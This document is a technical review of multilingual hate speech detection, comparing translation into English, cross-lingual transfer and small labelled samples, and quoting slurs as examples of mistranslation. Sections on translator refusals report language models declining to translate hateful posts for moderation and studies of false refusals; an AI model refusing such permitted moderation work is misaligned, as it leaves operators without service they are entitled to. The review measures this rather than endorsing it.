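Toxic-bert was trained on English comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled. The Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish test posts come from a later Jigsaw dataset in the same series, so their translations were fairly similar to the classifier's training data. Its AUC was between 0.88 and 0.96 in those four languages, and between 0.67 and 0.90 in the six other languages with plausible scores. An operator screening posts from a different platform will probably get results closer to the lower range.

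This matters less for the comparison between methods, because distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-toxicity was also trained on Jigsaw comments. Translation still scored higher in five of the six languages tested on other data, with margins from 0.09 in Russian to 0.21 in Ukrainian.

Translation can improve detection without making it good enough to use. In Thai, it raised AUC from 0.57 to 0.67, but the classifier would still rate a harmless tweet as more toxic than a toxic one in about a third of pairs.

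The Amharic score of 0.99, by contrast, seems too high. It means that the pipeline scored almost every hateful post above almost every harmless one, although people often disagree about which posts are hateful. The best classifier trained for Amharic scored 0.88 on the same posts. The winning pipeline used Llama 3.1 8B to translate from Amharic, which has about 280,000 documents in the web collection that Bell and colleagues used to measure language resources, compared with 428 million for German.

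The English classifier's near-perfect score on translated Amharic seems more likely to come from a flaw in the data or processing, because a small language model is unlikely to translate Amharic that well. Bell and colleagues don't comment on the score. Excluding Amharic, translation beat in-distribution classifiers in two of six languages, by 0.02 in Turkish and 0.01 in German. That is roughly a tie, which would still be a good result for a method that needs no labels in the target language.

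### Training on another language

Cross-lingual transfer is another way to use labels from a different language. A model trained on labelled Arabic posts, for example, can classify Persian posts without translation. Bokaei and colleagues tested this approach on 14 languages. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B on one language each, usually with about 9,000 posts, half of them hateful. They then repeated the experiment with two smaller models from Google's Gemma family.

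The table below gives macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for Gemma 4, the newer of the two models, after training on the test language, the best other language, or English.

| Test language | Trained on itself | Trained on the best other language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 78 | 80 (Urdu) | 60 |
| Hindi | 84 | 84 (Urdu) | 64 |
| Malay | 79 | 79 (Indonesian) | 51 |
| Indonesian | 84 | 81 (Arabic) | 55 |
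| Persian | 82 | 75 (Arabic, Indonesian) | 60 |
| Korean | 81 | 75 (Chinese) | 57 |
| Spanish | 92 | 83 (English, French) | 83 |
| French | 95 | 81 (English) | 81 |
| Urdu | 88 | 73 (Bengali) | 56 |
| Chinese | 86 | 71 (Korean) | 59 |
| Arabic | 93 | 71 (Urdu) | 60 |
| Turkish | 92 | 70 (German) | 67 |
| German | 96 | 73 (English, French) | 73 |

English was the best source, or tied for best, only for Spanish, French and German. It trailed the best source by 3 points for Turkish and by 11 to 28 points for the other nine languages. An operator who needs a Malay classifier but has no Malay labels would do much better with Indonesian data than with English data, provided the model classifies the posts untranslated.

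Training on the best source language can work about as well as training on the target language itself. Urdu posts were more useful than Bengali ones for detecting hate in Bengali, though only by 2 points. Bokaei and colleagues give Persian as another example, but their figures don't support their claim that models trained on Arabic or Indonesian outperformed the one trained on Persian. With Llama 3, the Arabic-trained model scored 80, the Indonesian-trained one 79 and the Persian-trained one 80. These scores are effectively equal, because the Persian test set has only 230 tweets. With both Gemma models, the Persian-trained version scored highest.

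A tie would still be useful to an operator with no labelled Persian posts. It may partly reflect a shortage of Persian data, since the researchers had only 2,060 Persian training posts, compared with about 9,000 in each of the other two languages.

### Choosing the source language

Someone without labelled posts can't test 13 source languages and keep the best, so Bokaei and colleagues looked for properties that predict a good source. They scored each pair of languages for similarity, based on features such as grammar and ancestry, and compared the scores with how well training on one language worked for the other. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Training also tended to work better when the two datasets were collected in the same years (a correlation of 0.35), and slightly worse when they differed more in the number of hateful training posts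 (−0.19).

Similarity between languages is therefore a sensible starting point, but not a complete guide. Labelled examples in Indonesian worked well for Malay, which is closely related. But Arabic examples worked almost as well for Indonesian as Indonesian examples did, although the two languages belong to different families. After reading examples, the researchers hypothesise that shared religious and political themes explain some of these cases.

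Bokaei and colleagues found that detection of explicit slurs and threats transferred well even between distant languages. For example, a model trained on Persian recognised a French death threat that contained a racial insult. Detection of sarcasm and historical references transferred badly, and a model trained on Urdu often missed Bengali sarcasm that a model trained on Bengali caught.

Training on several related languages might be safer than choosing one. The researchers identified five groups of languages that transferred well among themselves, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali, and trained one model on each group. In the text they report an average gain of 5.62 points over training on a single language, but the gains in their results table average only 2.9 points, and the reruns with the Gemma models gave 2.4 and 2.1. The group models were also trained on posts in the test language, so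 the gains don't apply to an operator who has no labelled posts in that language.

Bokaei and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to match the case of a language with no labelled examples. For each language in a group, they trained a model on the other languages and tested it on the one left out. In the group of Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian, this model beat one trained only on the test language in all four cases, by 2 to 5 points.

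This result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because all four scores, and their variation over repeated runs, are identical to those of the model that did train on the test language. The Arabic score is especially surprising because training on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian together supposedly gave 93 with Llama 3, while training on any single other language gave at most 67 with Gemma 3 and 71 with Gemma 4.

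### Translation against a related language

Bokaei and colleagues didn't test translation, and their English-trained model's score of 60 on untranslated Persian tweets doesn't show how well translation would work. Translating the tweets into English first would remove the difference in language, but the model would still have learned from English posts with different targets, political disputes and labelling rules. Translation might therefore raise the score above the 75 reached with Arabic data, or leave it well below.

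The researchers could easily test this by translating the 230 Persian tweets into English and giving them to the model they had already trained on English. Repeating this for all 13 languages would show where translation works better than using the best related language. Both methods could be scored against the same labels.

In the closest existing comparison, an older one using the Indian comments in MACD, Gupta and colleagues found that training on a related language worked much better than translating into English. They fine-tuned MuRIL, a model pretrained on Indian languages and English, on comments in one Indian language and tested it on the others. With the best source language, accuracy was between 70% and 79%. When they instead fine-tuned MuRIL on English abuse datasets and tested it on comments that Google Translate had put into English, accuracy was between 43% and 51%.

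The comparison favoured the Indian training comments, though, because they came from the same platform as the test comments and followed the same labelling rules, while the English data did neither. The translation scores are also suspiciously low. Macro-F1 was between 0.32 and 0.35 in every language, about what a program would get on balanced data by giving every comment the same label. A mix-up over MACD's reversed coding could have lowered these scores too. Gupta and colleagues suggest only cultural differences as a possible reason. Their experiment is good evidence that related languages can help, but not a reliable measure of how well translation works.

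### Labelling a few hundred posts

The same study also suggests a third option, labelling some comments in the test language. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned MuRIL on small random samples of such comments and averaged the results over five runs. The table compares MuRIL's accuracy after training on 500 of these comments with its accuracy after training on the full training set of roughly 18,000 to 20,000 comments in whichever other Indian language gave the best results.

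| Test language | Best other language, full training set | Own language, 500 comments | Own language, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 76.0% (Telugu) | 78.2% | 85.7% |
| Tamil | 78.7% (Telugu) | 79.5% | 88.4% |
| Telugu | 70.3% (Hindi) | 80.3% | 89.5% |
| Kannada | 73.3% (Telugu) | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Malayalam | 72.9% (Telugu) | 74.8% | 85.5% |

In every language, training on 500 comments in the test language gave higher accuracy than training on the full set in another language. Training on only 100 comments was nearly useless, with accuracy between 54% and 58%. The advantage also depended on the model. Gupta and colleagues built another model, AbuseXLMR, by further pretraining XLM-R on five million unlabelled ShareChat comments. With AbuseXLMR, training on the best other language worked slightly better for Hindi and Tamil, while 500 comments in the test language worked far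 better for Telugu and slightly better for Kannada and Malayalam.

One person could label 500 comments in under two hours at the MACD annotators' average of five a minute. Finding enough abusive comments is harder. Tonneau and colleagues measured a hate speech rate of 0.7% on Twitter, and at that rate 500 random posts would include three or four hateful ones. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by drawing on comments that users had reported or that contained words from a list of 15,000.

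An operator who prefers to translate could use the same few hundred labels to choose between translation systems, set a threshold and check whether harmless posts were scoring higher than abusive ones.

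## Translation quality, refusals and unfamiliar English

In the 17-language comparison, translation raised AUC by 0.21 in Ukrainian and lowered it by 0.03 in Arabic. Part of that difference comes from how well the direct classifiers performed in each language. The rest comes from the translation pipeline, where the translator can lose an insult or refuse a post, and the classifier receives English that differs from its training data.

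### How many insults must survive translation

A small model with invented numbers shows how these losses add up. Call the part of a post that marks it as hateful, such as a slur or a threat, its cue. Suppose translation keeps the cue in a share *q* of hateful posts. The English classifier flags a share *c* of those posts. It flags a smaller share *f* of the others, where it has only the surrounding words to go on. Recall is then

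$$\text{recall} = qc + (1-q)f$$

With *q* = 0.85, *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, recall is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71, so the pipeline would outperform a direct classifier with a recall of 0.65 but not one with a recall of 0.75.

Setting the formula equal to the direct classifier's recall, *d*, and solving for *q* gives the break-even point:

$$q^{*} = \frac{d - f}{c - f}$$

To match a direct classifier with a recall of 0.65, the translator has to keep the cue in 75% of hateful posts, and to match one with a recall of 0.75, it has to do so in about 92%. If the direct classifier's recall is above 0.8, no translator is good enough, because even perfect translation can't lift recall above *c*. The same translator can therefore be worth using in a language with only a weak ready-made classifier but not in one with thousands of labelled posts.

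False positives should be counted the same way, because a mistranslation can also put an alarming word into a harmless post. If this happens to 2% of harmless posts, and the classifier flags 70% of those and 5% of the rest, the false positive rate is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.063, compared with 0.05 for a direct classifier that avoids these errors.

That difference matters because most posts are harmless. Tonneau and colleagues measured a 0.7% rate of hate speech on Twitter, which is 70 hateful posts in 10,000. Raising recall from 0.65 to 0.71 would catch about four more of them, with about 129 more false positives. An operator should therefore compare the two methods' recall at thresholds that produce the same number of false positives.

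Machine translation sometimes adds offensive words. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) found added toxicity in 0% to 5% of translations, depending on the language. The output languages with the most added toxicity tended to be low-resource ones, so translation into English should add less.

Newer figures support this. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta's translation systems for 1,600 languages and compares them with older ones. Alastruey and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to flag translations that seemed more toxic than the original. For translation into English, it flagged 1.10% of NLLB's output, 0.25% of Gemma 3 27B's and 0.5% to 0.7% of the two new systems'. But the test sentences were professionally written and harmless, and they acknowledge that such material may rarely trigger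 the problem. Slang and misspelled posts could produce more errors.

### Lost information and unfamiliar wording

The value of *c* in the model depends on how well the classifier works on translated English, which may be less well than on English written by people. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, separated this problem from the loss of information. They studied six tasks, none of them hate speech detection, and used NLLB as the main translator. They compared RoBERTa, their main English-only model, with XLM-R, its multilingual counterpart of similar size.

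Translation can lower accuracy even when it preserves the meaning, because translated text tends to have its own style. But translation also lets developers use an English-only model, which is usually stronger than a multilingual one of the same size.

The researchers estimated these effects by translating English data into another language and back, then training and testing the same model on different combinations of original and round-trip text. The accuracies below are invented to show the method.

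| Training text | Test text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 90 |
| Round-trip | Round-trip | 84 |
| Original | Round-trip | 80 |

Training and test text match in the top two rows, so the drop from 90 to 84 reflects information that translation destroyed. The bottom two rows use the same test text, so the drop from 84 to 80 reflects unfamiliar wording. Each round trip involves two translations, so the researchers halved both drops, which here would give 3 points for lost information and 2 for unfamiliar wording. They measured the advantage of an English-only model separately by subtracting XLM-R's accuracy on the original English from RoBERTa's.

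Halving assumes that both translations do equal damage. Translating out of English is usually harder, so halving may overstate the loss from translating into English. But translating a machine-made Spanish sentence back into English is probably easier than translating a real Spanish post.

Across 15 languages, information lost in translation did more damage than unfamiliar wording, but the wording still had a noticeable effect. The total damage was greater in low-resource languages and in those distant from English. Translation did the most harm to multiple-choice science questions, which contain technical terms and short answers with little context, and little harm to five-sentence stories in simple language. A short post full of slang is probably more like the science questions.

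The advantage of the English-only model varied just as much. It was the most important factor in the story task, where the model has to use common sense to choose an ending, but it had no effect on predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews.

### Better translators and round-trip training

Artetxe and colleagues also tested ways to reduce both kinds of damage. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the translations supplied with the dataset gave an accuracy of 76.8%. Translating with NLLB instead raised it to 79.9%. Fine-tuning NLLB on text from the task and translating each example as a whole, rather than sentence by sentence, raised it to 83.8%.

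The choice of translator mattered much less for translate-train. Switching from the supplied translations to NLLB raised its XNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points with the same decoding method, compared with 3.1 points for translate-then-classify. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, but the results tables match the order given here.) This is probably because a bad translation in the training data is one flawed example among thousands, while a bad translation of a new post can directly cause a wrong decision.

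The largest single gain on XNLI came from changing the training data. The researchers translated each English training example into another language and back, then trained RoBERTa on both the originals and the round-trip versions, so the training data included the kind of English that the translator produces. With the same NLLB translations at test time, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 85.2%.

The table below shows accuracy on three of the six tasks. "Adapted" means that the researchers used both round-trip training and the fine-tuned translator.

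| Method | XNLI | Story endings | Review ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual transfer, XLM-R | 80.1 | 84.6 | 60.6 |
| Translate-train, XLM-R | 84.3 | 86.7 | 60.8 |
| Translate-then-classify, RoBERTa | 79.9 | 89.3 | 57.6 |
| Translate-then-classify, RoBERTa, adapted | 85.9 | 91.2 | 59.1 |
| Translate-then-classify, DeBERTa, adapted | 86.7 | 93.8 | 59.2 |

DeBERTa is a stronger English model than RoBERTa. With DeBERTa as the classifier, translate-then-classify gave the best results on four of the six tasks, and three of those results came from the adapted version. Translate-train did slightly better on paraphrase detection. On the review ratings, even adapted translation with DeBERTa scored below XLM-R on the untranslated reviews.

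### Why review ratings are the closest comparison

Predicting review ratings, a form of sentiment analysis, is the most like hate speech detection of the six tasks. Both depend heavily on tone and word choice, and both use text that ordinary people wrote in their own language. Several of the other test sets, including XNLI, began as English text that translators put into other languages, which may make them easier to translate back into English.

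If hate speech detection behaves like review rating, a stronger English model won't make up for what translation loses. *Translate, then Detect* found that translation usually beats ready-made classifiers, perhaps because Bell and colleagues compared it with a small model in most of the languages where it had an advantage. Artetxe and colleagues compared translation with a strong multilingual model, XLM-R, which they trained on the same English reviews as the English models.

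The comparison with reviews could overstate how well translation works for hate speech detection. A review usually gives several signs of whether the customer was pleased, while a hateful post may depend on a single slur. In Rivetti's Dutch tests, translation lowered scores by 0.1 points on book reviews and 5.4 on hate speech. The comparison could also understate the benefits of translation, because some hateful posts contain no insult and make sense only to someone who knows a stereotype or a historical reference. A stronger English model might recognise more of those posts.

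The exact effect sizes therefore don't apply to hate speech, but the remedies might. A developer with labelled English posts could translate them into Spanish and back, keep the labels and train on both versions, without needing any Spanish labels. Bell and colleagues expect this to help, though their own classifiers weren't trained this way.

Round-trip training carries an extra risk with hate speech. If the translator drops a slur, the training set gains a harmless sentence labeled "hateful", and enough of these would teach the classifier to flag harmless posts. Developers could reduce the risk by removing round-trip posts that have lost their insult. They should also test the resulting classifier on real translated posts, since the gain was only 1.2 points on the review ratings, versus 5.3 on XNLI.

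### Languages with more text on the web

Bell and colleagues looked for properties of a language that predict how much translation helps. They used the same two classifiers for every language, so that differences between languages would not come from changing classifiers. Toxic-bert classified the English translations, and distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-toxicity classified the original posts. They measured the benefit of translation as the AUC on the translations minus the AUC on the original posts.

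They compared this benefit with the number of documents in each language in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages. It contains 2.3 million documents in Kannada, 36 million in Thai and 605 million in Russian. Translation tended to help more in languages with more documents, and this held for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and NLLB.

The researchers reported that the benefit also rose with translation quality for Llama and NLLB. They estimated quality with COMETKiwi, a model that scores a translation without comparing it to a correct version. Web text and translation quality mattered more for NLLB than for the general language models.

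If this trend is real, translation could widen the performance gap between languages, a possibility Bell and colleagues raise. Suppose direct classification has an AUC of 0.75 in a language with plenty of web text and 0.65 in one with little. If translation adds 0.12 to the first and 0.02 to the second, both improve, but the gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Speakers of the second language would see more undetected hate speech, or have more harmless posts removed, than speakers of the first.

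However, the evidence for the trend is weak because it depends heavily on the languages with below-chance scores. If the labels for the five Indian languages were reversed, any real benefit from translation would appear as a loss. This would pull down the lower end of the trend, creating or exaggerating an upward slope.

As a rough check, the best scores for each language in the previous section don't support the idea that translation helps more where web text is plentiful. In seven of the languages with plausible scores, the best ready-made classifier was the same small multilingual model. Among those seven, translation helped most in Ukrainian and Turkish, with a gain of 0.21 in each, although both have far less web text than German, French, Italian or Russian. The gain in Russian, which has the most, was only 0.09. However, these scores come from the best translated pipeline in each language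 instead of a fixed one, and seven languages are too few to establish that translation helps more where web text is scarce.

The COMETKiwi estimates are also limited because they come from BOUQuET, the same collection of harmless, professionally written sentences that Alastruey and colleagues used. A system can translate those well and still mishandle slurs. The share of insults that survive translation, *q* in the model above, would be a more useful measure for an operator.

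### Does better translation always help?

Low-resource languages can also benefit most from translation in tasks other than hate speech detection. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models on multiple-choice knowledge questions in ten languages, both directly and after translation into English. With DeepSeek-v3.1, translation raised accuracy from 39.0% to 61.6% in Yoruba and from 72.0% to 80.0% in Sinhala. In Chinese, Spanish and German, it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

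The gains were larger where the translations were worse. This is possible because the gain is the difference in performance between translating first and using the original text, and both methods do worse in low-resource languages. The model answered Yoruba questions so badly that even a flawed translation helped. The questions were also originally written in English, and a general knowledge question can still be clear in clumsy wording that would make an insult hard to recognize.

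Better translation may also bring no benefit. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) used large language models to label the attitudes to language expressed in Luxembourgish news comments. The models did no better with human-corrected translations than with automatic ones, and neither set significantly improved on the original Luxembourgish. The researchers suggest that translation lost social and cultural meaning. Another possible reason is that Luxembourgish resembles German and French, which the models already handle well.

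Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that the choice of translation system changes how language models label Urdu posts for hate speech. A system that does well on ordinary text is a reasonable first choice, but only a test on offensive posts can show whether it keeps the meaning that hate speech detection depends on.

### Translations that soften a post

A translator can weaken an insult without making an obvious mistake. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced NLLB, sets the goal of translating toxic text faithfully without adding toxicity. But the tests of added toxicity described above measure only increases, so they can't detect softening. Alastruey and colleagues conclude that the systems they tested reliably preserve the toxicity of the source text, but their test sentences were harmless. The result therefore supports the claim that the systems don't add toxicity, but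 not the claim that they keep toxicity already in the text.

The main evidence that translation softens comments is older and comes from Portuguese. In *Should We Translate?*, Kobellarz and Silva (2022) used Perspective API to score Portuguese comments and their English translations. The translations consistently scored lower for toxicity, and the researchers recommended keeping comments in the original language. More recently, *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) scored posts in Portuguese because translation into English can lower toxicity scores, especially for highly toxic comments.

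Perspective may score the two languages differently, so a lower score doesn't prove that the translation is milder. In a small test, *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful English sentences into Portuguese with Google Translate and checked the translations by hand. Of the 50 translations, 34 scored higher than the originals, though they should have scored lower if translation always softened text. Perspective therefore seems to give higher scores in Portuguese whichever language the text started in.

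If translation lowers the scores of hateful and harmless posts by a similar amount, AUC hardly changes and a lower threshold solves the problem. But if the translator removes insults, hateful posts become hard to tell from harmless ones, and changing the threshold cannot recover the lost information.

Translation does soften some posts, though. Usman and colleagues inspected GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on their Spanish collection and linked 61 of them to regional slang or idioms, which Google Translate had often softened. They describe these as about 3% of the model's errors, but 61 is 3% of the whole test set of 2,039 tweets, so the true share is probably much larger.

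An operator can ask a large language model for a faithful translation. Kara-Isitt and colleagues told theirs to preserve the tone and intensity of each post and "not soften or sanitise" it. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English text, used a prompt that also called for the original level of aggression but allowed the model to replace slurs with equivalent expressions. That could hurt detection, because a classifier may recognise the usual slur but miss the substitute.

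The prompt can affect how much harmful wording survives translation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) preserved more of it by building prompts around translation examples that people had checked. The study translated Singlish, a Singaporean form of English, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, so the size of the gain may not apply to translation into English. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies measured how often the newest models soften hateful posts when translating them into English. Bilingual readers could measure this by rating the hostility of each post and its translation without knowing which was which.

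### When the translator refuses

A refusal can do more damage than a poor translation. If a language model returns an apology instead of translating a hateful post, the English classifier may give the apology a low score and let the post through. In the model at the start of this section, refusals on 10% of hateful posts would cut recall from 0.71 to 0.64, just below that of the weaker direct classifier. If the system detected those refusals and sent the posts to moderators who identified them correctly, recall would rise to 0.74.

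Bell and colleagues studied refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with safety training. They counted a translation as refused if Minos, a classifier that detects refusals, estimated the probability of a refusal at above 0.95. They then fine-tuned Llama on translation examples from the TowerBlocks dataset and repeated the test. The tuned version refused less often in every language.

To check these results, people read a sample of the original Llama's outputs that Minos had marked as refusals. The sample covered up to 5% of the marked outputs, with at least ten per dataset. All the Thai and German outputs were real refusals, but only 75% of the Malayalam, 70% of the Ukrainian and 40% of the Arabic ones were. (In their discussion, the researchers call the Ukrainian detection perfect, but their table gives 70%.) Minos therefore overestimated the original model's refusal rate in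 some languages, most of all in Arabic.

The tuned model translated every post in the sample. Bell and colleagues conclude that tuning can completely eliminate refusals in the languages they checked, but their samples are too small to support that. If a model translates ten out of ten posts, its true refusal rate on similar posts could still be as high as about 25%.

Tuning also raised AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with more web text. Fewer refusals probably explain part of this gain, but tuning also changed how the model translated posts it had never refused. Comparing AUC only on posts that the model translated both before and after tuning would separate the two effects.

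The researchers report that tuning the translator could make detection worse in low-resource languages. A model tuned on some languages may well become worse at translating others. But this finding also depends mostly on the languages with below-chance scores, where a reported loss could be a gain. It is therefore not a good reason for an operator working in Tamil or Kannada to reject a tuned translator.

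### How often newer models refuse

Language models can refuse to translate even ordinary text. *MultiSlav* (2025) used GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 to translate a standard set of test sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 0.55% of cases and PaLM-2 in 0.12%, always for sentences that touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, drugs or explosives. An English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish, but the safety filter blocked its translation into Czech, so a test in one language can't rule out refusals in another.

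Refusals were also rare in the more recent Urdu study, where Kara-Isitt and colleagues recorded 29 in about 22,800 attempts by five models (0.13%). GPT-4o accounted for 23 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B had two each, and Qwen 2.5 7B had none. Refusals by the same Llama model had led Bell and colleagues to try tuning, so its low figure here suggests that the prompt matters as well as the model. Many of the posts were harmless, so the rate for hateful posts alone could be higher.

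Models refuse more often when the task is to rewrite hate speech politely. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) gave this task to nine models, mostly from 2024 or earlier. The models refused or added moral commentary in about 3% to 32% of English cases, depending on the model and dataset. These rates don't apply directly to translation, where the model has to reproduce a text rather than improve it.

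Im and colleagues found that the models tended to refuse the more toxic posts. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as large among the refusals as in the whole dataset. The ratio was 1.49 for posts about religion and 0.81 for posts about gender and sex. If translation refusals follow the same pattern, the refusal rate could be low overall but much higher for attacks on foreigners or religious minorities. An operator should therefore count refusals separately for each target group, and send refused posts to a direct classifier or a moderator instead of treating them as harmless.

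## Slurs, idioms and coded words that translation changes

An operator can detect when a model refuses to translate a post, but a mistranslated slur is harder to notice because the result is usually a fluent English sentence with no sign that anything is missing. Alastruey and colleagues call this deleted toxicity, meaning that a translation contains fewer toxic items than its source, and they call the reverse added toxicity. Both hurt hate speech detection, but they concentrate on added toxicity because, in their experience, people who use machine translation find it the bigger problem.

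### GPT-3.5 on posts about LGBTQ people

In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) studied hate speech against LGBTQ people in Italian, Chinese and code-mixed English-Tamil, with English posts for comparison. They used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, for both translation and classification.

GPT-3.5 labelled each post as anti-LGBTQ or not, first in the original language and then in its own English translation. The translation prompt contained only an instruction to translate the sentence into English. Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 60% of each dataset, once with original posts and once with translations, and tested it on a held-out 20%. The table gives F1 for the hateful class.

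| Language | Posts | Hateful | Original | Translated | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,277 | 48.6% | 0.795 | – | 0.869 | – |
| Chinese | 2,011 | 38.0% | 0.746 | 0.684 | 0.815 | 0.766 |
| Italian | 5,000 | 40.2% | 0.599 | 0.536 | 0.838 | 0.742 |
| English-Tamil | 6,033 | 10.8% | 0.362 | 0.320 | 0.539 | 0.404 |

Without fine-tuning, translation lowered F1 by about 0.06 in Italian and Chinese and 0.04 in English-Tamil. Fine-tuning helped in every case, but the model trained on original posts still scored higher, by 0.10 in Italian, 0.05 in Chinese and 0.14 in English-Tamil.

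The fine-tuned results are the better evidence for Italian. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 flagged about 79% of the original Italian posts, and its F1 on the translated posts was lower than the 0.573 a program would get by flagging every post. After fine-tuning, the model caught 335 of the 402 hateful posts in the original Italian and 300 in translation.

Without fine-tuning, translation mainly hurt recall, which fell from 0.89 to 0.68 in Italian, from 0.74 to 0.66 in Chinese and from 0.50 to 0.29 in English-Tamil. Precision barely changed in Italian, fell slightly in Chinese and rose from 0.28 to 0.35 in English-Tamil. This is roughly the pattern that would appear if translation removed the words that signal hate speech, causing the classifier to miss more of it.

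### How one word changes the label

Native speakers of Italian, Chinese and Tamil helped the researchers look for translation errors in posts that GPT-3.5 had misclassified. The table shows six of the words and phrases they found.

| Language | Original wording | Meaning | GPT-3.5's version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | ricchione | Southern Italian slur for a gay man | "rich man" | Missed |
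| Italian | busone | Northern Italian slang used to mock gay men | "big bus" | Missed |
| English-Tamil | 9 | Coded word for a transgender person | "9 out of 10" | Missed |
| Chinese | 男同 | Short form of "gay men" | "men" | Missed |
| English-Tamil | serpala | "With a slipper", in a threat to hit someone | A person's name | Missed |
| Italian | Madonna puttana | Blasphemous outburst of anger | A literal sexual insult to the Virgin Mary | Wrongly flagged |

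The two Italian slurs seem to have been mistranslated because of their spelling. "Ricchione" resembles "ricco", the Italian for "rich", and the ending "-one" often means that something is big, which would explain why the other slur was translated as a bus. Both translations are grammatical, so a fluency check wouldn't catch them. The post that called someone a "ricchione" became a remark about a rich man, which contained nothing for an English classifier to flag.

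The coded number is a different problem, because GPT-3.5 copied the 9 correctly. The Tamil commenter uses the number to ask a named person, in effect, "aren't you trans?" GPT-3.5 translated it as a rating, which turned the taunt into a compliment. Checking that every number in the source also appears in the translation would not have caught this error.

The Chinese example is a post claiming that gay men have no shame and want to borrow other people's good reputation. GPT-3.5 translated it as a statement about men who have no shame, which is still rude but no longer attacks anyone for being gay. A toxicity classifier might still flag the translation, but a hate speech classifier would have little basis for doing so.

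The blasphemous outburst shows the reverse error. Italians use the phrase to vent anger, and a native speaker translated the whole post as English swearing. GPT-3.5 translated it literally into a sexual insult, which it then labelled anti-LGBTQ.

These examples show how translation can flip a label, but they don't measure how often it does. Chan and colleagues chose the nine examples they print to illustrate translation errors. Seven are missed hate and two are false positives. Translation also doesn't clearly explain every wrong label. GPT-3.5 dropped a brash slang word for gay people when translating one harmless Chinese post, then flagged the translation, even though removing the word should have made the post look less hateful.

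Even a perfect translation of the slipper threats might get the wrong label. A native speaker translated one as "Will beat you with slipper, fool", which doesn't mention gay or transgender people. The comments come from a YouTube collection described in *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues, 2021). They were posted on videos about LGBT topics, including prank videos. The annotators considered the preceding comments before labelling each one, but GPT-3.5 was given each comment alone.

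The researchers could have separated these causes by running the same classifier on the human translations they already had for the misclassified posts they printed. If a label became correct, that would suggest the machine translation caused the error. Otherwise, the likely cause would be the classifier, the missing context or the original annotation.

### Mistakes in the kappa figures

The Cohen's kappa scores that Chan and colleagues also report don't support their suggestion that translating may help with code-mixed text. They base it on English-Tamil, where translation raised the reported kappa from 0.200 to 0.246 even though F1 fell. But at least three of the printed kappas don't match the precision and recall printed beside them.

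The Chinese score for translated posts, 0.2463, is identical to the English-Tamil score, which suggests a copying error. Readers can recalculate kappa from precision, recall and the share of hateful posts, assuming that this share is the same in the tested posts as in the full dataset.

On that assumption, 380 of every 1,000 Chinese posts are hateful. Recall of 0.6597 means that the classifier catches about 251 of them. Precision of 0.7099 means that these make up 71% of the flagged posts, so it flags about 353 in all, including 102 harmless ones. It correctly leaves the other 518 harmless posts alone. Its labels are right for 251 + 518 posts, or 0.769 of the total. The agreement expected by chance is 0.353 × 0.380 + 0.647 × 0.620 = 0.535, so

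$$\kappa = \frac{0.769 - 0.535}{1 - 0.535} \approx 0.50$$

The same calculation for the other Chinese and English-Tamil results gives:

| Condition | Printed kappa | Recalculated kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, original | 0.588 | 0.59 |
| Chinese, translated | 0.246 | 0.50 |
| English-Tamil, original | 0.200 | 0.26 |
| English-Tamil, translated | 0.246 | 0.25 |
| English-Tamil, fine-tuned on originals | 0.245 | 0.49 |
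| English-Tamil, fine-tuned on translations | 0.347 | 0.35 |

The assumption about class shares seems safe, because it reproduces both reported kappas for Italian without fine-tuning, 0.141 and 0.096. The researchers probably used whole datasets to test the model without fine-tuning, since its recall of 0.6597 on Chinese matches 504 of the 764 hateful posts.

With the corrected figures, translation lowered kappa in Chinese by 0.09, not the printed 0.34. The apparent gain in English-Tamil becomes a loss of about 0.01, nearly a tie. After fine-tuning, the original text scores clearly higher than the translation (0.49 versus 0.35), although the printed values showed the reverse.

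### Newer models and coded words

Labels still change in translation, even though a newer model may well recognise "ricchione". Kara-Isitt and colleagues asked five language models to label Urdu posts, translate them into English and label the translations. Depending on the model, 16% to 32% of posts received a different label, and smaller open models changed their labels most. Translation quality accounts for part of the change. In a sample of 125 posts, three of the models changed 19% to 25% of their labels when NLLB translated the posts, compared with 12% to 15% for Google Translate.

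These rates measure consistency, so they don't show which label was right. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts counted as hateful or offensive only in English. The researchers describe these as "missed in Urdu", and some probably were, but others could be harmless posts that translation made toxic. Comparing both labels with the original annotations would show how many there were of each.

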